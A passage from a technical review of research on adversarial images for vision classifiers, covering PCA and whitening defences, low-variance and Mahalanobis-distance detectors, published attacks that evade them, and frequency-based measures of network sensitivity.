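Wadia and colleagues studied how whitening affects accuracy on new clean images. Their argument applies to any network whose first layer is fully connected and starts with random weights that favour no direction. At each training step, gradient descent adds multiples of the training images to the first-layer weights. The network's response to a new image therefore changes according to the dot products between that image and the training images. They proved that the network can learn only from these dot products and the training labels.

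Whitening makes the dot products between images less informative. If there are no more training images than pixels, whitening makes all the training images the same length and orthogonal to one another, so by this measure two 3s are no more alike than a 3 and a 7. If the defender computes the whitening from the test images as well, the test images are also orthogonal to every training image, and the network can do no better than chance, as experiments confirmed.

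When there are more images than pixel values, whitening removes only some of the information. But even at the largest dataset size, with about ten times as many images as pixel values, fully connected networks trained on whitened CIFAR-10 images performed 20% worse than those trained on the originals. A convolutional network also did worse after whitening, although the proof doesn't cover it. However, the fully connected networks needed only about a hundredth as many passes through the whitened data to reach the same training accuracy.

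Whitening doesn't always reduce accuracy. Tanay and Griffin's whitened SVM still classified new digits well, and Wadia and colleagues expected that capping the magnification of the smallest components would avoid much of the harm from whitening.

The study by Wadia and colleagues supports the view that fitting low-variance components as quickly as the rest can make a classifier less accurate. They didn't attack their networks, so the study doesn't measure whether whitening makes deep networks easier to fool. The direct evidence for that effect comes from linear classifiers.

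### Making the components sparse

An ordinary principal component usually gives some weight to nearly every pixel. Sparse PCA looks for high-variance directions that use only a few pixels each. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) compared the two as the first stage of a classifier. Each sparse component for MNIST used about 39 of the 784 pixels (5%).

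They also derived a certificate, a guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label. Let the rows of $W$ be the components and let a linear classifier compute the score $u^\top W x + b$. The margin $m(x)$ is this score multiplied by the true label, 1 or −1, so it is positive when the classifier is right. The weight vector on the original pixels is $W^\top u$, so by the usual formula for the distance to a linear boundary, a perturbation $\delta$ cannot change the label as long as

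$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{m(x)}{\|W^\top u\|_2}.$$

If the attacker can instead change every pixel by at most $\epsilon$, as in FGSM, the limit on $\epsilon$ is $m(x)/\|W^\top u\|_1$, where the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

Steunou and colleagues argued that sparsity reduces both norms and therefore enlarges the guaranteed region. The argument is much stronger for the L1 norm. In their formulation, every component has length 1 under both methods. Ordinary principal components are also orthogonal, so $\|W^\top u\|_2 = \|u\|_2$. Setting entries to zero and rescaling each component to length 1 does not by itself lower this value, which can rise if the sparse components overlap.

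By contrast, making a component sparse can greatly reduce its L1 norm. A component of length 1 spread evenly over 784 pixels has an L1 norm of 28, while one that uses 39 pixels has an L1 norm of at most about 6.2. For a classifier that uses one component, the guaranteed minimum change per pixel needed to alter the classification could therefore be about 4.5 times as large with the same margin. But the margin may change because the sparse component discards information.

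The experiments fit this pattern. Steunou and colleagues trained small networks with two hidden layers on 100 to 200 components and ran white-box attacks through the projection. Under FGSM with a change of 0.1 per pixel, accuracy on MNIST stayed above 95% with sparse PCA but fell below 80% with ordinary PCA. At 0.2 per pixel, it was around 70% with sparse PCA and near chance with ordinary PCA. The difference was even clearer under iterative attacks. When the attacks were limited by L2 distortion instead, the two methods performed similarly on MNIST for small perturbations.

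Steunou and colleagues also used a simplified version of CIFAR-10, in which the network had to tell airplanes from frogs in greyscale images. Sparse PCA again did better than ordinary PCA, though its advantage was smaller against an attack that used the network's outputs but not its gradients.

These attacks took the projection into account, but the experiments included no network without PCA, so they show only that sparse PCA was better than ordinary PCA and not whether either was better than no defence. They also don't show whether convolutional networks, on which the original method failed, would benefit. The certificate doesn't settle this, because it is exact only for linear classifiers.

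### Combining PCA with adversarial training

Bhagoji and colleagues suggested that their defence would work well alongside adversarial training, which makes new adversarial images throughout training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Adversarial training barely helped a linear SVM in their tests, but they expected more from combining the two methods in neural networks.

Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025), in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, found instead that a PCA projection lowered both the clean and attacked accuracy of adversarially trained networks. This held on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They used a deep linearly gated network, in which each internal gate switches on or off depending on which side of a flat boundary the image lies on. They put the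 projection in the input layer and widened the other layers to make up for the lost capacity. The attack, a 40-step version of FGSM, took the projection into account.

Rao and colleagues explained this by noting that PCA minimises the distance from the data to a flat surface, while adversarial training increases the distance from the data to the gates' boundaries. These are different surfaces, so the two objectives don't necessarily conflict.

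Another possible reason is specific to MNIST, where most pixels are close to black or white. A network that takes the pixels directly as input can learn to ignore changes of up to 0.3 by treating everything darker than mid-grey as black. After a projection, each value depends on many pixels, so this strategy is harder to use.

The result may not apply to stronger networks. In the same study, an adversarially trained, fully connected network without PCA labelled only 66% of clean digits and 50% of attacked digits correctly. A convolutional version reached 98% and 79%.

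Rao and colleagues also compared the gates' weights with the leading principal components. On MNIST, the weights of adversarially trained networks overlapped less with the first 12 components than those of ordinary networks. If robustness came mainly from relying on high-variance components, one would expect more overlap. But the measure also depends on the overall size of the weights, so it doesn't directly show how the networks divided their weight among the components.

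### Projection for novelty detection

A classifier must keep enough information to tell all its classes apart, which limits how much a defender can discard. Lo, Oza and Patel (2021) argued in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* that heavy projection is better suited to a task with only one known class. A one-class novelty detector trains on images of, say, the digit 8 and then has to flag anything else. It usually does this with an autoencoder, which reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The attacker tries to increase the reconstruction error for 8s and reduce it for everything else.

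Lo and colleagues applied PCA to the autoencoder's internal features instead of to the pixels. At each position in the feature map, they kept a single component across all the channels. They then compressed the map to eight numbers and reversed both steps before reconstructing the image. They learned the components from the known class during training, so when that class is the digit 8, even an unfamiliar digit tends to come out looking like an 8. This gives the unfamiliar digit a large reconstruction error, which the detector uses to identify it.

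The table shows the mean AUROC over ten detectors, one for each class. The attack is an iterative version of FGSM. An AUROC below 50% means the attack made known images look more novel than unfamiliar ones.

| Data | Defence | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 96.4% | 5.1% |
| MNIST | Adversarial training | 96.1% | 35.7% |
| MNIST | Adversarial training and PCA | 97.3% | 70.6% |
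| CIFAR-10 | None | 55.0% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 54.6% | 14.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training and PCA | 57.7% | 24.6% |

On MNIST, PCA improved both the clean and the attacked results, which it did not do for Rao and colleagues' classifiers. The two experiments differ in both the task and where they apply PCA, so we can't tell which difference matters. On CIFAR-10, the detectors were barely better than chance even on clean images, and the attack still reversed their ranking with the defence in place.

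The attack in the table already used gradients that passed through the PCA step. Lo and colleagues also designed two attacks specifically against their defence. One tried to make the features nearly the same before and after the projection, so that the projection would have little effect. The other tried to push the projected features away from those of the clean image. Both added a term to the original attack's objective, and giving that term more weight made the attack weaker. These two failures are limited evidence that no better attack exists, because logarithmic barriers also failed against the whitened-tail detector before Carlini and Wagner found a more direct attack.

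## Later detectors built on the same idea

Carlini and Wagner could evade the whitened-tail detector because it measures a fixed set of directions in pixel space, and an attacker can avoid changing the image along them. Other detectors check for similar traces inside the network or within a single image, or alter the low-variance components and check whether the label changes. Few of their designers tested them against an attacker who knew how they worked.

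### Statistics from the network's layers

Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, looked for traces of adversarial images in the low-variance components of a hidden layer. They ran PCA on the outputs of a late layer of the deep convolutional network VGG for 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and compared them with those for 4,000 adversarial images made with Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS optimisation attack. The two groups overlapped along the first two components. The adversarial images varied less than the clean ones along the first 500 to 700 of the layer's 4,096 components and more along the last 1,000 to 1,500, where some were 5 or 10 standard deviations from the mean.

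A classifier trained on the tail coordinates separated the two groups with over 99% accuracy, but Li and Li did not adopt it. They reasoned that the tail contributes almost nothing to the network's decision, so an attacker who knew about the detector could erase the traces and keep the wrong label. Carlini and Wagner's attack on the whitened-tail detector does this in pixel space.

Li and Li built their detector on the convolutional layers instead. A layer with $K$ filters produces $K$ numbers at every position in the picture, so a single image supplies a whole sample of $K$-dimensional points. They ran PCA on such points from clean images and divided each coordinate by its standard deviation $s_j$. For a new image with $n$ positions, they computed the average size of each coordinate:

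$$a_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\frac{|z_{pj}|}{s_j},$$

where $z_{pj}$ is coordinate $j$ at position $p$. They added the minimum, the maximum and three percentiles of the layer's outputs.

A cascade of linear SVMs, one per layer, uses these statistics. Each SVM clears the images that look safely normal and passes on the rest, and the cascade flags only the images that no SVM clears. Its detection rate is therefore the product of the fractions of adversarial images passed on at each layer, and its false-alarm rate is the same product for normal images. For AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, Li and Li set each SVM to pass on 97% of the adversarial images that reached it, which gives a detection rate of about $0.97^5 \approx 86\%$.

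No single layer of AlexNet gave an accuracy above 79%, but the cascade reached 83.4%, with an AUROC of 90.7%. On VGG, its accuracy was 90.7%, and Fuxin Li reported an AUROC of 93.5% in *Characterizing adversarial examples in deep networks with convolutional filter statistics*. Although the AlexNet cascade's training had included only L-BFGS images, its accuracy was 97.3% on abstract patterns that an evolutionary algorithm had produced to fool the network.

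It isn't clear that low-variance components contribute much to the cascade's detection. In AlexNet's first layer, the averages $a_j$ for L-BFGS images differed only slightly from those for clean images, and by a similar amount across the components. The L-BFGS images also had lower peak filter responses than clean ones, which may have helped the cascade detect them regardless of any differences in the low-variance components.

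Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the first SVM of the cascade and trained it on C&W images that were not designed to evade it. On MNIST it detected 62% of them and wrongly flagged 37% of clean images. On CIFAR-10 it detected 56% and wrongly flagged 40% of clean images.

Carlini and Wagner also reported that the whole cascade would flag 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. They described a cascade that rejects an image if any classifier does, but Li and Li's cascade flags an image only if all of them do. Under Li and Li's rule, adding a second classifier with the same rates and independent errors would cut false alarms on MNIST to 14% and detection to 38%. The detector looks weak against C&W images under either rule, although Carlini and Wagner tested only the first layer and only small images.

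Averages of absolute values, maxima and percentiles have a usable gradient at almost every point, although Li and Li expected these statistics to resist gradient-based attacks because they are not differentiable everywhere. The cascade also gives an attacker several chances, since it accepts an image as soon as one SVM classifies it as normal.

### Components of a single image

An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a covariance matrix for the whole collection would have about 23 billion entries. Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020), in *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, avoided this by running PCA on each picture separately. They treated its 224 rows as 224 data points with 672 values each. If $X$ is the picture as a matrix of rows and the columns of $W_k$ are its first $k$ components, the reconstruction from those components is

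$$X_k = X W_k W_k^\top.$$

These components describe how the rows of a single picture vary, so they differ from picture to picture. A low-variance component here is therefore not a direction in which photographs in general vary little.

Jere and colleagues summarised each picture by a pair of numbers, the $(k, p)$ point:

1. Classify the full picture and record the label.
2. Remove the remaining component with the least variance, reconstruct the picture and classify it again.
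3. Repeat until the label changes, and record the number of remaining components as $k$.
4. Record the network's probability for the original label at that point as $p$.

Suppose a network labels a picture an ostrich with 180 components but a cat with 179. Then $k = 179$, and the ostrich label depended on fine detail. If the label of a clean cat picture didn't change until only 20 components were left, its $k$ would be 20. A second classifier, trained on the pairs $(k, p)$, learns to tell clean pictures from adversarial ones.

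The experiment covered three ImageNet networks and three attacks: C&W; DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary; and the Jacobian saliency map attack, which changes a few influential pixels. For each combination of network and attack, Jere and colleagues used 100 adversarial and 128 clean images. Their classifier was right 94.81% of the time when they trained and tested it on the same combination, and 93.36% when they tested it on the others.

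These samples are small. Even a test on all 228 images from one combination would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Jere and colleagues don't describe how they divided the images between training and testing. A detector that always answered "clean" would be right for 56% of the images.

Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022), in *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, repeated the experiment with more attacks, including projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack that keeps every pixel change within a fixed limit. They used a smaller network (ResNet-18) and 500 photographs, and defined $p$ slightly differently, as the network's score for the new label.

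| Attack | Attack setting ε | Accuracy, logistic regression | Accuracy, small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.03 | 69.5% | 72.0% |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 64.0% | 70.5% |
| FGSM | 0.5 | 81.0% | 84.0% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 79.5% | 82.5% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 58.5% | 77.0% |
| DeepFool | 0.01 | 83.5% | 86.0% |
| DeepFool | 0.1 | 84.5% | 85.0% |
| C&W | – | 99.0% | 99.0% |

If the test sets held equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, guessing would score 50%. The method was nearly perfect against the C&W attack and much weaker against FGSM and PGD. The whitened-tail detector showed the opposite pattern on photographs.

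The C&W attack stops when the wrong label is barely ahead of the right one. Gupte and colleagues found that the right label had the second-highest score in 96.4% of their C&W images, so removing a little detail was enough to restore it. In every one of these images, the first new label to appear was correct, so they proposed returning that label whenever the detector flags an image. This worked for all C&W images on ResNet-18, but for only 28% of FGSM images at 0.03 per pixel, because FGSM had changed the scores of many classes at once.

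The $(k, p)$ point therefore seems to measure mainly how close an image is to the boundary between two labels. An attacker could respond by raising $\kappa$, the setting that makes the C&W attack continue until the wrong label has a clear lead. A more thorough attack would require the wrong label on the reconstructions $X_k$ as well as on the full image, much as Carlini and Wagner beat the switched-off-units test by fooling several copies of the network at once. Gupte and colleagues suspected that an informed attacker could bypass the method, but neither group tried such an attack.

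### Adding noise to low-variance components

*Efficient detection of adversarial images* (Yadav, Mundra and colleagues, 2020) also uses the label's stability, but returns to principal components of the whole dataset. Its detector, PERT, adds random noise to an image's last $C$ coordinates instead of measuring them, then rotates the result back into pixels and classifies it. It repeats this up to $T$ times and flags the image if the label ever changes.

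Yadav and colleagues gave two reasons for the design. Citing Hendrycks and Gimpel, they argued that adversarial noise falls mainly on the least significant components. They also expected adversarial images to lie near a decision boundary, so that random noise would often move them across it. On CIFAR-10, with noise added to the last 1,000 of 3,072 components, they reported the following rates.

| Noisy copies, at most | Clean images flagged | FGSM detected | L-BFGS detected | PGD detected | C&W detected |
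|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2% | 50.0% | 89.2% | 55.0% | 96.5% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 63.5% | 92.5% | 65.1% | 98.2% |
| 25 | 1.9% | 75.3% | 95.0% | 75.1% | 100% |

Differences of a few points mean little here, since another table in the same paper lists 69.4% for FGSM with ten copies and the same number of components.

A simple model suggests why C&W images are so easy to catch. Suppose that the boundary near an image is flat, that the image is at distance $d$ from it, and that $n$ is the unit vector perpendicular to it. Let $n_T$ be the part of $n$ that lies in the noisy components, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise along each of them. The noise then moves the image towards or away from the boundary by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sigma\|n_T\|$. One noisy copy crosses the boundary with probability

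$$\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma\|n_T\|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

A C&W image with $\kappa = 0$ has $d$ close to zero, so each copy has about an even chance of crossing the boundary. The chance that at least one of five copies crosses is $1 - (1/2)^5 \approx 97\%$, close to the measured 96.5%. FGSM and PGD often push an image well past the boundary, which would explain why PERT misses more of those images.

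Under this model, an attacker might evade PERT by pushing the image $3\sigma\|n_T\|$ beyond the boundary. Each copy then has only a 0.13% chance of changing the label, and the chance that at least one of 25 copies does so is about 3%, not far above the 1.9% rate for clean images. As with the $(k, p)$ point, this requires a larger distortion. Leaving the tail unchanged would not help the attacker, because PERT adds its own noise there.

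Yadav and colleagues also built an "adaptive" version called APERT, where "adaptive" refers to the number of noisy copies, not the attacker. After each copy, APERT combines the changes in the network's output probabilities into a running score, and it stops once the score is high or low enough. This reduced the average number of copies from 13 or more to about two. APERT detected 84% to 98% of adversarial images, depending on the attack, while wrongly flagging about 5% of clean ones.

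They wrote that their method performs well against the attack that Carlini and Wagner had used to break PCA defences. However, they tested it with the standard C&W attack, and none of their four attacks took PERT into account.

### The last 32 components

Cheng and colleagues returned to measuring the tail directly. They took the 32 coordinates with the least variance, without whitening them, and argued that an attack stands out most there. Let $p_i$ and $p_i'$ be an image's coordinates along component $i$ before and after a perturbation $\delta$. As noted earlier, a perturbation independent of the image raises the variance by at most the average of $(u_i^\top\delta)^2$. Since $u_i$ has length 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $(u_i^\top\delta)^2 \leq \|\delta\|^2$. Therefore

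$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i')}{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)} \leq 1 + \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

(The paper's ratio contains $\|\delta\|$, although its derivation gives $\|\delta\|^2$.) The right-hand side grows as $\lambda_i$ shrinks, and Cheng and colleagues concluded that adversarial images become easier to distinguish.

But the inequality gives only an upper bound on how much a perturbation can increase the variance. With the tail variance of 0.00001 assumed earlier and a distortion of 0.169, the bound allows a nearly 2,900-fold increase, whereas an evenly spread perturbation less than doubles the variance. An attacker who avoids component $i$ leaves its variance unchanged, however small $\lambda_i$ is. The argument shows only where a perturbation of a given size could be most visible, which helps in choosing components.

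Their full detector combines these coordinates with 13 measurements of loss curvature, one at the input and the others at layers of the network. It learns the usual range of these 45 numbers from clean images, without any examples of attacks. Its overall AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 94.9%, but performance varied widely between attacks. It was almost perfect against FGSM and PGD with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, but reached 94.3% against C&W, 84.6% against DeepFool and 82.5% against an attack that changes one pixel.

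The low-variance coordinates alone gave an overall AUROC of 88.5%, compared with 86.0% for the curvature measurements alone. Adding just four of the coordinates to the curvature measurements raised the AUROC to 92.3%, and increasing the number of coordinates from 32 to 64 brought no further gain. A detector that used 32 high-variance components instead did no better than chance.

The result against C&W images seems to conflict with Carlini and Wagner's finding of no detectable difference on CIFAR-10. The curvature measurements probably explain part of the discrepancy. The size of the attacks may also matter. Cheng and colleagues allowed a distortion of up to 1, while Carlini and Wagner's attacks averaged 0.169. A perturbation that used the whole allowance would affect the variance about 35 times as much as one of that average size.

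Cheng and colleagues did not test an attack aimed at the detector. By the earlier calculation for evenly spread weights, avoiding 32 of the 3,072 pixel components would lengthen the perturbation by only about 0.5%. The attacker would also have to keep the curvature measurements normal, and the effect of that is harder to estimate because the measurements depend on the network.

### Mahalanobis distance between network features

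The most widely used relative of the whitened-tail detector comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It measures how far an image's features, the outputs of a network layer, lie from those of any known class. Let $f(x)$ be the features of image $x$ and $\mu_c$ the average features of class $c$. The detector uses a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, computed after subtracting each training image's class mean. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

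$$D(x) = \min_c\, (f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c).$$

To see the connection with whitening, write $\Sigma = V\Lambda V^\top$, where the columns $v_i$ of $V$ are the principal components of the features and the diagonal of $\Lambda$ holds their variances $\lambda_i$. Then $\Sigma^{-1} = V\Lambda^{-1}V^\top$. With $y_i = v_i^\top(f(x) - \mu_c)$ for the nearest class,

$$D(x) = \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i} = \sum_i \left(\frac{y_i}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}\right)^2.$$

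The squared distance from the mean is the sum of the squared whitened coefficients. In the two-pixel example from the first section, the clean image has whitened coefficients of 1.84 and 1.41, so its squared distance is 5.4. Brightening both pixels by 3 raises it to 7.1, while changing them by 3 in opposite directions raises it to 35.

The whitened-tail score is nearly the same quantity, restricted to the last $m$ components in pixel space. The score is the variance of the tail coefficients, which equals the average of their squares minus the square of their average. If the coefficients average about zero, the score is about the sum of their squares divided by $m$.

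Lee and colleagues also shifted every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the distance before scoring an image, which helped separate normal images from abnormal ones. They then combined the scores from several layers, using weights learned from clean and attacked images. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 99.9% against FGSM, 99.6% against an iterative version of FGSM, 91.6% against DeepFool and 95.8% against C&W. When the attacked images used for training came only from FGSM, the AUROC fell to 78.1% against DeepFool but only to 93.9% against C&W.

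The detector seems to need some examples of attacks in its training data. When Cheng and colleagues trained versions of it on clean images alone, for a different network, the AUROC against C&W on CIFAR-10 was 83.7% with one anomaly detector and 58.7% with another.

### Which feature components do the work

Lee and colleagues derived the Mahalanobis distance from a model in which each class's features are normally distributed and all classes share the same covariance. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) doubted that this model explains why the detector works, because the features of trained networks don't fit it. To find the actual reason, they split the distance into contributions from high-variance and low-variance principal components.

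The experiment used a ResNet with 512 features, trained on CIFAR-10. A simple classifier using only the first nine components of the features labelled 94.1% of images correctly, the same as one using all 512. A classifier using the other 503 components reached 20.5%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

For detection, the pattern was reversed. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested how well each part of the distance separated CIFAR-10 images from SVHN images, which are photographs of house numbers.

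| Components in the distance | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 93.9% |
| 1 to 9 | 88.1% |
| 10 to 512 | 94.1% |

Discarding the components that matter for classification did not make detection worse. Replacing the class means with a single overall mean did not make it worse either, and left the AUROC at 93.9%. FGSM images also varied more than clean ones along the low-variance components, as Li and Li had found for L-BFGS images. In a test on adversarial images with another network, the distance computed from only the tenth component onwards came within about 3 percentage points of the full score.

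This supports the choice of low-variance components for detecting unusual inputs, including attacks that ignore the detector. It also recalls why Li and Li dropped their tail classifier. An attacker can alter components that hardly affect the label and still keep the wrong label. In a network's features, the attacker can't set these components directly and can only change them through the pixels. But the distance is differentiable, so the attacker can use gradient descent to search for suitable pixel values.

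### Attacks on detectors that use features

Carlini and Wagner had already attacked a related detector by Feinman and colleagues, which estimates how densely the training images of the predicted class surround an image's features. On CIFAR-10, ordinary C&W images had a higher density than their clean originals 80% of the time. The detector uses Euclidean distance, which high-variance components dominate, so it may have missed the signal that Kamoi and Kobayashi later found in the other components.

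On MNIST the density detector caught ordinary C&W images. Carlini and Wagner then evaded it by adding a penalty for low density to the attack's loss, though the mean distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice. The attacker didn't need the defender's data, because a density estimate from a separate 5% of the training images worked equally well.

*A Simple Unified Framework* includes a white-box test of the Mahalanobis detector itself, but with meaningless images instead of slightly altered photographs. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a direct attack on it, also for an unusual kind of image: one that differs greatly from the original while the network keeps the original label. The attacker minimises

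$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x'), y) + \beta\, d_{\text{Maha}}(x'),$$

where the first term is the classification loss for the original label $y$, the second is the Mahalanobis distance of the altered image's features, and $\beta$ sets its weight. A further condition keeps the distortion above a minimum.

On CIFAR-10, with a distortion of about 12, the detector caught every adversarial image when the attacker ignored it, but none when the attack included the distance term. A detector fitted to separate data also caught none, so the attacker only had to know the type of detector.

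This attack shows that an attacker can control the distance through the pixels, even while making very large changes. It doesn't show how much distortion an ordinary adversarial image would need to evade the detector, since an ordinary attacker has to change the label with a small perturbation. Changing the label and evading the detector may not conflict much, because the Mahalanobis distance is measured to the nearest class. Moving an image's features towards the average of the wrong class tends to produce both the wrong label and a low score.

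The detector is still a standard point of comparison. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) includes it in its experiments. The table lists the reported results for each of the five kinds of detector, along with any tests against an attacker who knew about the detector.

| Method | Where it looks | Data | Reported result | Test against an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade, Li and Li | Outputs of convolutional layers | ImageNet | Accuracy of 83.4% (AlexNet) and 90.7% (VGG) | None; the first SVM did poorly even against ordinary C&W images |
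| $(k, p)$ point, Jere and colleagues | Rows of a single image | ImageNet | 93.36% across networks and attacks; 58.5% to 99% in the follow-up | None |
| PERT, Yadav and colleagues | Label changes after noise on the last 1,000 pixel components | CIFAR-10 | 75% to 100% detected, 1.9% false alarms | None |
| Least significant components, Cheng and colleagues | Last 32 pixel components and loss curvature | CIFAR-10 | AUROC of 94.9% over eight attacks | None |
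| Mahalanobis distance, Lee and colleagues | Features from several layers | CIFAR-10 (ResNet) | AUROC of 91.6% to 99.9% | Detection fell from 100% to 0% on greatly altered images that kept their label |

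## What the failures say about the low-variance account

Informed attackers defeated the whitened-tail detector, and the projection defence did not help convolutional networks. Whether these failures count against the low-variance account depends on how one interprets the account. Discussions of it often treat three claims as one, though they need different evidence.

| Claim | Main evidence | Verdict |
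|---|---|---|
| Common attacks leave unusual energy in the tail | On photographs, FGSM images stood out perfectly, but C&W images did not | True of some attacks |
| Every adversarial image has unusual energy in the tail | Carlini and Wagner fooled networks without changing the tail | False |
| Networks are vulnerable because they depend on the tail | Projection made linear and fully connected models harder to fool, but not convolutional ones | Supported only for the simpler models |

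FGSM images can have unusual tails even if the network ignores the tail, and a network that depends heavily on the tail can still be open to attack through other components.

### What a restricted attack shows

We can judge how much the network depends on the last components by how much longer a perturbation has to be to succeed without them. We learn very little from the fact that such an attack can succeed.

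For a linear classifier with weights $w$, let $L$ be the length of the shortest successful attack and $L_K$ the length of the shortest one that uses only the first $K$ components. The tail's share of the classifier's squared sensitivity is then

$$1 - \frac{\|U_K^\top w\|^2}{\|w\|^2} = 1 - \left(\frac{L}{L_K}\right)^2.$$

In the earlier example with weights $(1, 20)$, an attack that avoids the second direction still succeeds, but its length rises from 0.1 to 2, and the second direction accounts for 99.75% of the squared sensitivity. If avoiding the tail made an attack only 10% longer, the tail's share would be 17%.

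The formula also gives a rough estimate for a neural network, because a network is close to linear over small enough changes to its input. But the comparison has to be between attacks on the same network with and without the restriction. Carlini and Wagner's comparison of convolutional networks doesn't meet this requirement, because they trained a new network for each projection.

### Frequencies as a substitute for components

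Researchers have made this comparison using frequencies instead of principal components. As noted earlier, the principal components of photographs resemble waves, and a short calculation shows why. Take a single row of pixels, and suppose that the covariance between pixels $p$ and $q$ depends only on their separation, $c(p - q)$. If the row wraps around at the ends, multiplying a wave by the covariance matrix gives

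$$\sum_q c(p-q)\,e^{i\omega q} = \left(\sum_r c(r)\,e^{-i\omega r}\right) e^{i\omega p}.$$

Multiplying a wave by the covariance matrix gives the same wave times a constant. Every wave is therefore an eigenvector of the matrix, and the constant is the variance of the images at that frequency.

Real photographs fit this only approximately, since the sky tends to be at the top and the subject in the middle. MNIST fits poorly because of its black border. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, averaged the spectra of CIFAR-10 images and found most of the energy at low frequencies, so high-frequency waves are low-variance directions.

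Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, ran the C&W attack on ImageNet photographs, restricting it to the lowest frequencies. The relative lengths below are the square roots of the ratios of their mean squared errors.

| Frequencies allowed, in each direction | Number of dimensions | Success rate | Relative length of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 1.0 |
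| Lowest eighth | 2,352 | 100% | 1.6 |
| Lowest sixteenth | 588 | 95.5% | 2.4 |
| Lowest thirty-second | 147 | 56.0% | 2.4 |

The lowest eighth makes up only 1/64 of the dimensions. If the network were equally sensitive to every direction, confining the attack to these dimensions would have made the perturbation eight times as long, but it became only 1.6 times as long. By the formula above, these frequencies account for about 40% of the squared sensitivity.

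An average direction in the low-frequency group therefore has about 42 times the squared sensitivity of an average direction outside it. This is the opposite of the inverse-square-root rule, under which sensitivity should be greatest where images vary least. But there are so many other frequencies that together they contribute more than half of the total, so high frequencies matter even though low-frequency attacks succeed.

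Random noise led to a similar result. Guo and colleagues added noise of fixed length to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The noise changed the label more often when they confined it to low frequencies, and most often when they confined it to around the lowest eighth.

### Which frequencies networks respond to

Yin and colleagues measured sensitivity one frequency at a time by adding a single wave of length 4 to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and recording the error rate. An ordinarily trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. According to *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), Tsuzuku and Sato found the same pattern in 2019. In *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (2023), random noise also did more damage to an ordinary network when the noise contained more high frequencies.

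These results favour the low-variance account, since the networks responded strongly to waves that photographs hardly contain. However, a wave of length 4 is more than 20 times as long as Carlini and Wagner's average perturbation on CIFAR-10, so the experiment may be weak evidence about the smallest attacks.

Yin and colleagues also found that the perturbations PGD produced against the ordinary network were spread evenly across frequencies, whereas the inverse-square-root rule predicts that they concentrate at high frequencies. But an evenly spread perturbation has a far larger share of its energy at high frequencies than a photograph does, so it can still leave an unusual tail.

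Other measurements differ on where attacks put their energy. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) reported in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* that the differences between clean and adversarial images lie mainly at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues warned that such statistics depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbation.

In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly compared sensitivity with the variation of clean images. They split 1,000 ImageNet photographs into small blocks and expressed each block as a sum of cosine waves. They then added noise to one frequency at a time, with a fixed limit on the total change, and measured how much the classification loss rose. Sensitivity generally fell as frequency rose, with some oscillation.

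The table gives the correlation between a network's sensitivity at each frequency and how much clean images vary at that frequency. The colour channels record how far a pixel's colour shifts from grey towards blue or red.

| Network | Brightness | Blue channel | Red channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, a transformer | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50, convolutional | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| WideResNet-50, convolutional, adversarially trained | 0.70 | −0.17 | −0.41 |

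A positive correlation means that the network is more sensitive where images vary more, which is again the opposite of the inverse-square-root rule. ResNet-50, the ordinary convolutional network, showed no linear relationship for brightness. This exception is important because all three networks were much more sensitive to brightness than to colour.

The results of Liu and colleagues and Yin and colleagues may conflict less than they appear to. Yin and colleagues' map for ImageNet extends only to waves with 31 cycles across the picture. Liu and colleagues used blocks that were typically 8 pixels wide. The slowest wave completes half a cycle per block, or about 14 cycles across a picture 224 pixels wide, and the fastest completes 98. A network most sensitive somewhere in between could produce both results. On CIFAR-10, though, Yin and colleagues covered every frequency and found high sensitivity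 almost throughout, so the decline in sensitivity may be specific to larger pictures.

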